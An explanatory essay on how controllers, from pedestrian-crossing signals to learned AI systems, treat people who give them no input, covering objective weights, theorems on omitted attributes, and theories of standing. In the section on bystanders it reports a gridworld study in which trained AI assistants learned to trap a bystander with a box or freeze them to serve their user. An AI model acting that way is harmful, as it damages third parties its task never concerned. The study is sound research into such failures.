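# Accounting for people affected by an AI controller who give it no input

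## People affected by a controller that receives nothing from them

At an ordinary stand-alone pedestrian crossing in London, the signal stays green for vehicles until somebody on foot presses a button. Transport for London's *Green Person Authority* (2021) calls this the crossing's "normal state". Drivers get a green light without doing anything, but a pedestrian has no effect on the signal without pressing the button. Ames's *TfL adds more green by default pedestrian crossings* (2025) counts 21 exceptions in London, where the default is reversed. The City of Irvine's *Pedestrian Signals*, a guide for residents of the Californian city, describes the usual arrangement. It says that without a press, "the traffic signal assumes no pedestrian wishes to cross", and the walk phase is skipped.

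Besides green time at crossings, automated systems allocate things such as electricity in a shortage and attention on online platforms. They do so based on what people send them, including button presses, votes, ratings and complaints, but some of the people affected send nothing. How to account for these people is a question for engineering, law and moral philosophy as much as for AI research. Much of the evidence comes from systems that don't learn. The London crossing, for example, follows fixed rules.

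### The parts of a controller

A controller is a system, learned or rule-based, that repeatedly decides how to divide a shared resource. At a pedestrian crossing, the resource is seconds of green, and engineers also use the word "controller" for the computer that runs the signal. Pressing the button sends the controller a "call", as Jefferson County's *How do signals for pedestrians work?* explains, and the call stays in place until the walk signal comes, so pressing again adds nothing. The press is an input, meaning anything a person does that the controller registers.

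A controller's objective is the quantity it is built to maximize or minimize, such as the total time that vehicles spend waiting. A simple crossing doesn't compute such a total, but the engineers who set its timings had one in mind. In *SDOT Policy for Traffic Signal Cycle Time, and Pedestrian Signal Timing*, a memorandum for Seattle's transport department, Emery, Chang and Rasmussen (2021) admit that American practice for decades put private vehicles ahead of everyone else.

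A weight is the number that sets how much one person's or group's outcome counts in the objective. Suppose a controller minimises

(car weight × total car delay) + (pedestrian weight × total pedestrian delay).

If a traffic signal controller gives pedestrians a weight of zero, an hour's wait on the pavement adds nothing to the weighted total of delay it tries to minimize. According to Streetsblog's *Making Traffic Signals Fair for Pedestrians* (2018), the civil engineer David Levinson has proposed giving a pedestrian at least as much weight as a passenger car. That would help only pedestrians whose delay is included in the total.

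A constraint is a limit that the controller must respect even when doing so makes it do worse on its objective. Seattle's engineers now calculate crossing time for someone walking at 3 feet per second, where they used to assume 3.5. On a street 60 feet wide, that gives pedestrians 20 seconds instead of about 17, even when cars are queuing. The memorandum that sets this walking speed also caps the full signal cycle at 90 seconds downtown, but this cap is not absolute, because staff can exceed it for special events, detours and incidents.

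A controller's default behaviour also affects people who give it no input. Seattle gives pedestrians an automatic walk phase in its denser districts, which hold roughly 65% of its signals. Elsewhere, they may have to press a button. Because of this policy, a pedestrian who doesn't press the button can get a walk signal in one neighbourhood but not in another. One test for extending the automatic phase is whether people press the button in half of all cycles for most of the day. A junction where pedestrians have given up on pressing the button would fail that test, though it could still qualify based on the number of pedestrians.

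Learned systems can also affect people who give them no input. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as a function that takes some input X, together with the preferences that stakeholders state, and returns an outcome Y. When X is fixed, the system works like an election, with stakeholders as voters and possible outcomes as candidates. Someone who states no preferences casts no vote, so their situation could become much worse without changing Y, unless somebody had written facts about them into X.

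### Four reasons for silence

An affected party without input is someone who bears the consequences of a controller's decisions but gives it no input. Several fields have a name for roughly this person. *Appendix A* of the AI risk guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, separates end users from affected individuals and communities, who "do not necessarily interact" with the system. *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harms from AI, calls such people passive stakeholders.

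A controller may affect a great many people who give it no input. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people or groups who had not interacted with the system. This finding may not apply to controllers that allocate resources, because the most common cause was malicious use, much of it through deepfakes. Public reports also favour sensational cases, and an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that most harm fell on the person using the system. The databases record single events, so a traffic signal that delays people on the same street by forty seconds a day for twenty years would hardly show up in them.

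Labels like "passive" and "non-interacting" leave out why a person is silent, and the reason determines what could be done about it.

Some people are present but undetected, such as pedestrians who do not press the button at a crossing. *Understanding Pedestrian Signals* (2015), by the North Carolina advocacy group BikeWalk NC, says that people may not see the button, realise they have to push it, or reach it in time. In Levinson's *Testing Pedestrian Flow and Delay Estimation from First-Actuation Latency* (2026), observers at 11 junctions in Sydney counted 1,744 pedestrians and 513 presses. Most of the others, 1,187 people according to the study's *Supplemental Information*, obeyed the signal without pressing, presumably because someone else had already called the green or it was already showing. The record is still incomplete, because later arrivals normally leave no trace once the controller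 has stored a call. One person waiting looks the same as thirty, and an engineer who took presses for people would have counted fewer than a third of them.

Part of the crowd is recoverable from the timing. Where many people walk, somebody presses soon after the last walk phase ends. If people arrive at random at a steady rate, that rate can be estimated as

λ = K / (ΣY + ΣC),

where K is the number of cycles with a press, ΣY adds up the waits before the first press in those cycles, and ΣC adds up the full waiting periods in which nobody pressed. For the Sydney junctions this gave about 806 arrivals. Levinson had to multiply by nearly 2.2 to reach the true total, partly for people who never pressed and partly for people who came in groups. When the study predicted each crossing from all the others, the average error was still about 24%, and the correction existed only because someone had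 stood on the pavement and counted.

Sensors are a more direct way to account for people who give the controller no input. Streetsblog's *New Traffic Signals in London Will to Give Pedestrians the Green Light* (2018) described signals that detect how many pedestrians are waiting and adjust their timing to match. Someone still has to decide how much weight the pedestrians' time should get relative to the drivers'.

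Other people are outside the system. A family living beside the junction may breathe exhaust from its traffic but never cross there. They are non-users, meaning people who do not use the system, whether or not it affects them. A sensor at the kerb would miss them, and a button would not help them, since they are not waiting for a green light. They can give their views if asked, but it is hard to know whom to ask and where to stop. For software that screens job applicants, *ECHO* reasonably lists the applicants' families among those affected, and it would also be reasonable to add the family's landlord. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, ask whether everyone is a stakeholder once a system faces the public. They interviewed twelve people with indirect ties to AI, recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums.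 A neighbour who has never heard of the system is harder to recruit than people in these groups, who already have something to say.

Sensors and surveys cannot reach future users. Someone who moves to a valley in 2050, for example, will live with whatever water today's pumping leaves in the ground. The number of future users is also uncertain, and it depends partly on how much is pumped now, since fewer people will settle where the wells have run dry. If today's planners misjudge what these people will need, nobody can correct the mistake until the water is gone.

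Infants and some patients are present and fairly easy to detect, but they cannot express themselves. Instruments can provide a fair amount of the missing information, such as whether a room has become too cold for a newborn during a power cut. But they cannot measure how a patient who can no longer communicate would choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one. Another person has to judge that, and the patient cannot object to the judgment. Some patients expressed views while they could, which can guide that person, but infants have left no such record.

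The categories overlap. For example, a baby asleep in a flat above the junction is outside the traffic system and also could not complain about it, even if asked.

### Preference, interest and consent

Designers who want to do right by silent people can mean three different things by it.

A preference is a ranking of outcomes. A commuter who would rather wait ten seconds than forty has a preference about signal timing. A person has an interest in whatever makes their life go better or worse, whether or not they have expressed a preference about it. The newborn in the cold room has an interest in the electricity supply but no opinion about it. Consent is an act by which someone permits something that affects them. A household that signs up to lose power first in a shortage, in exchange for cheaper bills, has consented to those cuts, even though it may strongly prefer to keep the lights on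 when a shortage comes.

Silence is evidence about a wish only if people who have the wish and people who lack it would stay silent at different rates. Future users and infants are silent whatever the plan, so an observer cannot infer from their silence whether they are content with it.

When nobody presses the button at a pedestrian crossing, that is only weak evidence that nobody wants to cross, and the more annoying the button is to use, the weaker the evidence. For *Long wait times may cause walkers to bypass pedestrian crossing beacons* (2025), researchers from IIHS, a US road-safety institute, watched more than 3,000 people cross at sites in North Carolina. Fewer than two-thirds pressed the button at a type of beacon that takes a while to stop the traffic, compared with four in five at a faster type. Suppose one person comes to cross at the slower beacon every other minute, and a third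 of these people don't press. Then somebody came to cross in a quarter of the minutes without a press.

Not pressing the button is no evidence about people's interests, because those who skipped it had as much interest as anyone in drivers stopping. The lead author's explanation was that people do not want to wait if they think they can cross safely. However, drivers were more than twice as likely to yield when the slower beacon showed red as when it was off.

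A designer cannot safely infer a silent person's preference by asking someone else. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked 2,449 people in the US and the UK about AI that handles welfare claims faster but makes more mistakes. Claimants could be more averse to this trade-off than non-claimants, and non-claimants could misunderstand what claimants preferred. An average over the whole population, most of whom are not claimants, would have hidden this.

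Consent requires more than either of the others. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, set out five conditions for it. The person must receive accurate information about likely benefits and harms (disclosure) and must understand it (comprehension). They must act without coercion (voluntariness), be mentally and physically capable of consenting (competence), and have a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline (agreement), which includes being able to withdraw later. The pedestrian who never saw the button does not meet the disclosure condition, the infant does not meet the competence condition, and future users meet none of the five.

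Silence can sometimes reasonably count as agreement. NATO adopts some texts by circulating a draft with a deadline, and the text passes if no member objects. The members know about the draft, know that silence means yes, and can object by letter. Without those conditions, silence does not imply agreement. In *Johnson v. Elliott County Board of Education*, an American court traced the maxim "silence gives consent" to a presumption, and discussed an earlier ruling that the maxim did not apply where nonvoters had had no opportunity to express disapproval. European data-protection law is stricter. Recital 32 of the GDPR, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 32 UK GDPR* reproduces in the British version, requires "a clear affirmative act" and rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. Mondaq's *Pre-Checked Boxes Do Not Constitute Valid Consent Under GDPR* describes a court applying that wording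 to a website that had ticked the box for its visitors. The rule covers personal data and does not bind traffic engineers, but its reasoning does not depend on personal data being involved.

Designers cannot solve this problem by asking everybody about everything. When Friedman and others redesigned a web browser to seek proper consent for cookies, their tests led them to add minimal distraction as a criterion. People who face constant requests over trivial matters may be numb to them by the time an important one arrives, or may start to accept and refuse by rote. A junction would also work less well if it sought informed consent from every passer-by. For most people who give no input, designers will therefore have to work from someone's estimate of their interests.

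### The order of the work

Accounting for affected people starts with listing them, because every later step covers only the people on the list. Friedman and colleagues' design method also starts by identifying direct and indirect stakeholders. Who belongs on the list is partly a factual question, such as who breathes the exhaust, and partly a moral question about who has standing, meaning whose interests must be counted in the decision. One school of thought holds that everyone affected should also have a say.

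The next step is to estimate what the people on the list stand to gain or lose. The estimate has no effect until someone builds it into the controller as a weight in the objective, a constraint, or a different default. An automatic walk phase is one such default, and it works without anyone having to measure the pedestrians' wishes.

Estimates become outdated, and the people who make them usually work for the operator. These are reasons to have a proxy representative, a person, office or model that speaks or decides for someone who is absent. The proxy can press for a new estimate when the old one no longer fits.

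The last step is to provide a remedy for people the controller harms anyway. Li and colleagues observe that people who never used a system often have to rely on indirect and inefficient routes, such as suing the developer. A working remedy also helps correct the list of affected people, since a complaint may be the first sign that someone was left off it.

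## What optimisation does to people left out of the objective

Leaving a group out of a controller's objective has the same effect as including it with a weight of zero. If the group needs part of a resource, the controller will treat that part as available for someone else.

Suppose a controller divides 10 units of electricity between two groups of equal size, A and B, during a shortage. Each group's benefit is the square root of its share, so the first units help more than later ones. If the objective includes only A's benefit, A gets all 10 units. The total benefit is then √10, or 3.16, while an equal split would give 2√5, or 4.47. The tenth unit adds only 0.16 to A's benefit and would have added 1.00 to B's, but B's gain isn't in the objective.

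Now suppose B's benefit counts with weight w. The controller maximises

√a + w√b, where a + b = 10.

The controller moves units between the groups until giving a little more to either one would add the same amount to the objective. If A gets a units, B gets b units and B's weight is w, this happens when 1/(2√a) = w/(2√b), which gives b = w²a. Because the weight is squared, a low weight reduces B's share more than it appears to. With a weight of 0.1, B gets one hundredth of what A gets.

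| Weight on B | A's share | B's share | A's benefit | B's benefit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 0.31 | 3.46 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

A weight of one half leaves B with 2 of the 10 units. B's benefit is 37% lower than under the equal split, but the total is just 5% lower, so an engineer who checked only the total might not notice anything wrong.

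The exact numbers depend on the square root. If benefit rose in proportion to each group's share, any weight below one would leave B with nothing. The total would not show this, because it would be 10 for every division.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about objectives that include everything that matters but trade those things off at the wrong rates. For any possible outcome in which nothing can improve unless something else gets worse, some objective of this kind leads to it, however bad the outcome is overall. Giving all 10 units to A is such an outcome, because the only way to help B is to take something from A. The proof shows that these objectives exist, but not how often designers would choose one. Still, it is a reason not to assume that giving pedestrians or neighbours some weight in the formula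 is enough to protect them.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens when a designer puts only some of the things that matter into an objective. Their model describes the state of the world by L attributes, each of them a number. A person called the principal cares about all L, but the AI agent's objective covers only some of them. The model rests on these assumptions:

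- The principal's utility is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- A state is possible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit, and the cost also rises whenever any attribute rises. More of one thing therefore uses up room for the others.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The agent's objective is continuous, rises with every attribute it includes and ignores the rest.
- The agent keeps going until its objective is as high as the possible states allow.

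Under these assumptions, if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If an omitted attribute were still above its lower bound, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the room this freed under the cost limit to raise an attribute in the objective. That would increase the objective, so the state would not be final. The two-group example works the same way, with B's share as the omitted attribute and zero as its lower bound.

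Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this needn't be bad for the principal, since the omitted attributes may hardly matter. Their second theorem gives a condition under which it is very bad. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads out of the set, either because the state becomes infeasible or because utility drops too low. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

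Square-root benefit doesn't satisfy this condition, because B's benefit can't go below zero. The condition would hold if each halving of a group's share reduced its benefit by the same amount, because total benefit would then fall without limit as B's share approached zero.

The paper's worked example is a platform that ranks content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the objective. Overall utility rises for a while and then drops, as the system increases revenue and engagement by reducing diversity and well-being. The same happens whichever two attributes are in the objective. Because utility rises at first, a short pilot of such a system could look like a success.

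Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that compactness is the wrong condition. The condition rules out any utility function with a floor, but an incomplete objective can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. It also doesn't guarantee harm, since the lower bounds may be high enough to stop the decline early. Neth suggests comparing the outcome with the starting point. Suppose some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Then fully optimising the incomplete objective leaves things worse than doing nothing.

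In the two-group example, this condition, which Neth calls Actual Balance, holds for every starting division that uses all 10 units and gives something to both groups, because √a + √b is then more than √10. A controller that counts only A and starts with 9 units for A and 1 for B will reduce the total benefit from 4.00 to 3.16.

### From attributes to people

Neth allows that one attribute could be one person's well-being and another could be someone else's, as long as the two can be compared. The proof then applies unchanged. Taking a little from the person left out and giving it to someone in the objective raises the objective's value.

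The reason to care carries over less well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too. Midas had reason to correct his omission because he suffered from it himself. A designer who leaves the neighbours out of a traffic controller's objective lacks that reason, because the neighbours breathe the exhaust and the designer doesn't.

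In their model, the principal is the user, designer or company on whose behalf the agent acts. If the principal is a company that doesn't care about the neighbours, a controller that drives their well-being to its lower bound may be perfectly aligned. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also allows the principal to be an individual affected by the system, and on that reading the same controller is misaligned. Which reading is right depends on who has standing, and no theorem can settle that.

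The total also means something different when it covers several people. Someone who gives up some beauty for more happiness, and is better off overall, has no complaint. But suppose A and B start with 2 units each while the other 6 go to waste, for a total benefit of 2.83. A controller that counts only A will give A all 10 units, which raises the total to 3.16 but leaves B with nothing. Actual Balance doesn't hold here, so Neth's condition gives no warning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left aggregating several people's preferences to future work.

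Leaving people out of the objective can also be harmless. The theorem assumes that raising one attribute always limits how far the others can be raised, but that isn't true of everything people share. For example, a street light put up for drivers also lights the pavement for pedestrians, at no extra cost.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to see when omission hurts. They consider an AI system that repeatedly chooses between two options on behalf of many people. A list of numbers, θ, describes each person's preferences, and a list of the same length, ψ, summarises the effect of all the system's choices. A person's welfare, compared with choosing at random, is

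θ · ψ,

meaning that you multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. It follows that if the system does the best it can for A alone, someone with the same preferences as A gets the best result available, without ever having been counted. Someone with exactly opposite preferences gets the worst. Most people who are left out will land somewhere in between, depending on how far they happen to agree with A. Drivers and pedestrians want opposite things from each second of green, so a traffic controller rewarded only for cutting vehicle delay is close to the worst case.

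The theorem also describes only the end of the optimisation process. It doesn't predict how fast a controller will get there, and many never get close. A fixed-time signal, for example, doesn't optimise anything once engineers have set its timings. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), another theoretical paper, proves that an incomplete objective can still improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. An operator who replaces a crude timing plan with a powerful learned controller could therefore make pedestrians worse off without changing the objective.

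### Repairing an incomplete objective

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the agent increase its objective only in ways that leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any increase then benefits the principal, provided the objective correctly reflects what the principal wants from the included attributes. If A and B start with 2 units each and 6 are unused, A would end up with 8 and B would keep 2, for a total benefit of 4.24.

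It is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A rule requiring this has another problem when applied to people, because it preserves whatever position they start from. If an earlier controller left someone with nothing, that person will go on having nothing.

A limit on harm is more flexible. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive procedures that maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any individual or group. In the two-group example, the simplest equivalent is to require that B get at least 3 units. If the objective still counts only A, this requirement only raises B's minimum, so B will get exactly 3 units and whoever sets the minimum in effect decides B's share.

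Another option is to keep revising the objective. At regular intervals, a human looks at the state of the world and either gives the agent a new objective or switches it off. Without further assumptions this achieves nothing, because the agent might destroy much of an attribute the objective omits for a tiny gain in one it includes before the human can react. The only safe choice is then to switch the agent off at once.

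Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, so it reduces omitted attributes only as far as its objective requires. The human should then include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a small increase in an attribute divided by the extra cost. Utility is then certain to rise, as long as the agent doesn't change the world too much between revisions of the objective. If the objective can include only one group in the example, it should include whichever has less at the time. Starting with 9 for A and 1 for B, the controller would work only for B until the shares were close to equal.

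Combining the two remedies makes utility converge to the highest level possible. At each revision, the objective contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds everything else constant.

Neth replies that a designer who could do this wouldn't need an incomplete objective. Doing so requires measuring every attribute and its effect on utility, and people use simplified objectives because they can't measure these things. A less demanding approach, which Neth calls "chill optimization", requires only a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse. When they get worse, the operator stops and tries to write a better objective.

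Relying on the operator to notice harm may be good enough when the operator feels it. It is much less use to people who give the controller no input, because the operator won't learn of their losses unless somebody checks. The operator of a junction can see queues of cars in the data and will hear from annoyed drivers. When there are no queues or complaints, the operator may conclude that all is well, even if the controller is harming other people.

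### Assistants that disempower bystanders

The results so far are arithmetic and proofs. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) instead trained AI assistants in a simulation to see how they affected people they weren't serving. The assistant helps a user, while a bystander acts in the same space and has interests that the assistant's objective leaves out.

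To measure the effect on the bystander without knowing what the bystander wants, they used empowerment, a measure of how much control someone has over what happens next. For person i in state s, it is

E = I(actions of i over the next H steps ; state after H steps | current state s).

I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a person picks at random among four moves, each leading to a different square. The move determines which of the four squares they end up on, so empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes surround the person and every move leaves them where they are, knowing the move doesn't reduce uncertainty about their position, so empowerment is zero.

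Yang and colleagues add up a person's empowerment over a whole episode, with later steps counting slightly less. They then compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same environment:

disempowerment = bystander's total with the reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant.

If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The reference in the experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

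Their theorem concerns what they call local trade-offs. These are actions that, compared with the reference assistant, raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least some amount δ. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference assistant does, added up over the episode. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. If

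η × δ > ε,

the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. This is close to bookkeeping, since it amounts to the losses being larger than the gains. But it does identify the thing to look for, which is an assistant that repeatedly chooses actions that help its user at someone else's expense. Closing off a narrow passage is one such action, if it helps the user. Whether trained assistants actually behave this way is a question for experiments.

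The experiments used small gridworlds, where simulated agents move between squares and walls and boxes block the way. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, earn a point for reaching it, and then get a new goal somewhere else. Depending on the version, the assistant can push adjacent boxes, push and pull them, or move any box on the grid without having a body. One version also lets it freeze the bystander for four steps. The assistant learns by trial and error over 250 rounds of training. In the main version, its reward is the user's empowerment, and it doesn't know either person's goal.

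In one hand-designed layout, the assistant learned to push a box that trapped the bystander in a hallway. This increased the user's empowerment, but the assistant could have helped just as much by stepping aside. It never pulled the box back. An assistant that could only push boxes was less useful to the user but disempowered the bystander about as much. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, it learned to do so, even though its reward did not refer to the bystander.

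Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the hallway layout by varying the positions of the goals and a key. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway itself, and the assistant couldn't push the box to where it would block the hallway. The effect also appeared when the user and the bystander had different goals, as long as both needed the same hallway.

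In a larger set of computer-generated environments, disempowerment occurred in between 27% and 96% of them, depending on the assistant's objective and capabilities. The rate varied widely between objectives even on identical layouts, so the layout alone doesn't determine the harm. More capable assistants didn't always cause more harm. With a suitable objective, a more capable assistant may be able to help its user while harming others less.

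The most direct way to change the objective is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this on the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander reached more goals than before and the user reached fewer, as the two-group example would lead you to expect, since A also loses something when B starts to count. Other methods of making an agent care about others also require choosing how much the user should give up.

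### How far the gridworld results reach

The gridworlds show that an assistant can learn to harm a bystander without any hostile instruction, even when a harmless action would have helped its user just as much. One clear case is enough to establish this. The percentages, however, depend on how Yang and colleagues generated the layouts. Their procedure finds a square where the user can be trapped and puts boxes around it, then places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path, so the user starts with a lot to gain and the bystander with a lot to lose. Real offices and pavements aren't built this way, so 27% shouldn't be read as a minimum rate for deployed assistants.

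The measurements are also cruder than the definition. To estimate someone's empowerment, the program tries each possible first move, lets everybody move at random after that, and records where the person ends up. This detects the effect of a box left in a doorway, but it can miss the effect of what the trained assistant would have done next. The comparison with a random assistant is also debatable, because most bystanders would probably want to know whether they are worse off than with no assistant.

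Perhaps the simulation's biggest simplification is that the bystander follows a fixed route-planning program and never adapts, however often the assistant gets in its way. A real person could move the box, complain to the user or find another way round, any of which might make the harm smaller than in the simulation. People can also adapt in ways that hide the harm. Someone who finds the hallway blocked every morning may stop using it, and a controller that learns from use will then be even less likely to keep it clear.

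Empowerment can be measured without asking the bystander anything, but it measures only control, and people have other interests. Losing access to an empty corner can lower it as much as losing access to the exit. A family breathing exhaust beside a junction may become ill long before it loses any ability to move around. A newborn has almost no control over the temperature of a room, so an assistant that turned off the heating might not reduce the child's measured empowerment.

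## Deciding whose interests count

The researchers placed exactly one bystander in each assistant's gridworld, so they already knew whom the assistant could affect. With a traffic controller, somebody has to identify the bystanders and list them.

The risk researcher Seth Baum identifies three sets of choices in building an AI system around people's ethical views: standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). The same division works for interests, and standing comes first.

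A designer who promises to serve humanity as a whole must still decide whose interests count. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that values broad enough for everyone to share, such as justice or welfare, are too abstract to give an AI system a working objective. An engineer told to promote welfare at a junction, for example, would have to decide whether to include the family breathing the exhaust.

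### Everyone affected

The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) traces it to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Part of its appeal today is that it seems to solve a puzzle described in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015). Democracy is rule by the people, but the people can't settle by a vote who "the people" are, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote.

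*The Right to AI* (2025) applies the idea to systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place. It argues that citizens should be able to deliberate on what data these systems use, what objectives they pursue and how people can get redress.

It is hard to say who is affected by a decision. Suppose a city can afford to retime a junction or repair a footbridge, but not both. Each project would change things only for the people who use that junction or bridge. If "affected" means that the decision changes your situation, nobody knows who should have a say until the decision has been made. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out this problem in 2007. The sensible fix is to include both groups, since each could gain or lose depending on the choice.

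But the same money could have paid for a library, or for vaccines in another country. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) therefore extends the principle to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. In the 2007 article, quoted by Lagerspetz, Goodin accepts that this would mean giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He grants that this is impractical and suggests looking for feasible arrangements that come close to it.

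Lagerspetz thinks the argument is valid and that it ruins the principle. The principle was supposed to draw boundaries around decisions, and it doesn't draw any. Looking for the closest feasible arrangement doesn't help much. If the whole world can't feasibly vote on a junction, it doesn't follow that the whole country should, because whatever makes a world vote a bad idea may also count against a national one.

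Goodin isn't worried about including too many people. He argues that if everyone votes purely on their interests, people with nothing at stake will vote at random, and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, in which a million unaffected people can also vote. But random votes cancel only roughly. If each of the million tosses a coin, the gap between the two sides will typically be around 1,000 votes. Even if the 1,000 affected people all agree, they will lose about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, the majority's side will lose about four times in ten.

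People with no interest in the matter might stay at home, which would remove the problem. But Lagerspetz mainly objects that real voters don't vote at random but on trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices, and "nosy" preferences about how other people should live. If just 1% of the million voted against the 1,000 out of dislike, they alone would cast 10,000 votes.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

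One reply is to include nearly everyone but give most of them very little influence. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey proposed that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A stake is the difference the decision makes to someone's interests, so feeling strongly about it isn't enough to have one.

Suppose eight drivers and three pedestrians vote on whether to lengthen a walk phase. Each driver would lose 1 unit of benefit and each pedestrian would gain 5. The proposal fails by 8 to 3 if each person has one vote, but passes by 15 to 8 if votes are weighted by stakes.

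Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that rises more and more slowly, like the square root. When the choice is between x and y, each person's vote gets the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|.

If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests better, the option with the higher total of f(I) across everyone always wins, because each side's weights add up to the total f(I) its voters would gain if their option won instead of the other. Since f flattens out, a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. The rule also prevents cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A.

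This greatly weakens the objection that the all-affected principle includes nearly everyone. Someone on another continent may have a stake in a London crossing, but one so small that leaving them out would rarely change the result. The million coin-tossers have no stake, so they get no votes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still need to vote when their stakes are known, because the stakes show how much the choice matters to each person but not which option is better for them. Everyone on a street has a large stake in whether it becomes one-way, for example, but an outsider couldn't tell which residents would benefit. People who give no input don't vote, so someone else has to judge which option is better for them.

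Brighouse and Fleurbaey's more basic principle for such cases is that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. People who can represent themselves should do so. For those who can't, their share of power should go to the trustee most likely to take correct account of their interests. Experts get no extra votes, because knowing how signals work doesn't give an engineer the right to represent anyone, but they can still persuade voters.

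The proposal depends on somebody measuring the stakes, which gives that person a lot of power. If the controller's operator does the measuring, it may overstate the drivers' stakes for its own benefit.

### Only those under its authority

A rival view, the all-subjected principle, is meant to shorten the list by giving people a claim to a say only if they are subject to the authority that makes the decision. Lagerspetz cites Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to sit in the legislature.

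Applied to controllers, this principle leaves out most of the people who give no input. In a city that fines people for crossing on red, it counts pedestrians, who are subject to the signal, but excludes a family breathing exhaust beside the junction. It also excludes people knocked over by a delivery robot, because the robot has no authority over them. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* makes a similar objection about states, whose decisions often seriously harm people they don't govern.

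The list may not be that short, either. Most states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency abroad. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin infers that those foreigners should be able to vote on at least the laws that apply to them. But being subject to a law can matter very little to a person. Lagerspetz, a middle-aged academic with little property, is subject to many Finnish laws that someone in that position could neither obey nor break.

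### Being counted and having a vote

These views conflict less than they seem to, because taking someone's interests into account when making a decision is different from giving them a vote in it.

The all-subjected principle is only about who should get a vote. Someone can accept it and still think a traffic engineer should consider harm to the neighbours' lungs. The all-affected principle is usually about votes too, and people usually justify it by saying that people should govern themselves. That justification doesn't cover infants, who can't govern themselves yet.

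Being affected by a decision, even badly, isn't always enough to earn a vote on it. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which several people want to marry someone who loves somebody else. The choice affects all of them, but they don't get to vote on it. The chapter ties claims to influence to essential interests, meaning those that bear on people's ability to develop and to run their own lives. Choosing whom to marry is part of running one's own life, so a vote by the suitors would violate what the principle protects. A claim to influence need not be a claim to a vote, since people may be able to exercise influence through protest, legal standing or advocacy groups.

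Goodin's argument starts with votes but supports a claim to have one's interests counted. People who don't exist yet can't vote, but Goodin notes that the principle concerns affected interests, and that guardians already look after the interests of children and the infirm elderly. Lagerspetz replies that this isn't participation, because the unborn can't authorise anybody to act for them. Appointing a representative may lead to better decisions, but in Lagerspetz's view it doesn't fulfil a right to take part. Whether people who don't yet exist can be wronged is a separate problem. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal covers both being counted and taking part. Their basic principle supports a claim to be counted, and their voting rule applies to people who can speak for themselves.

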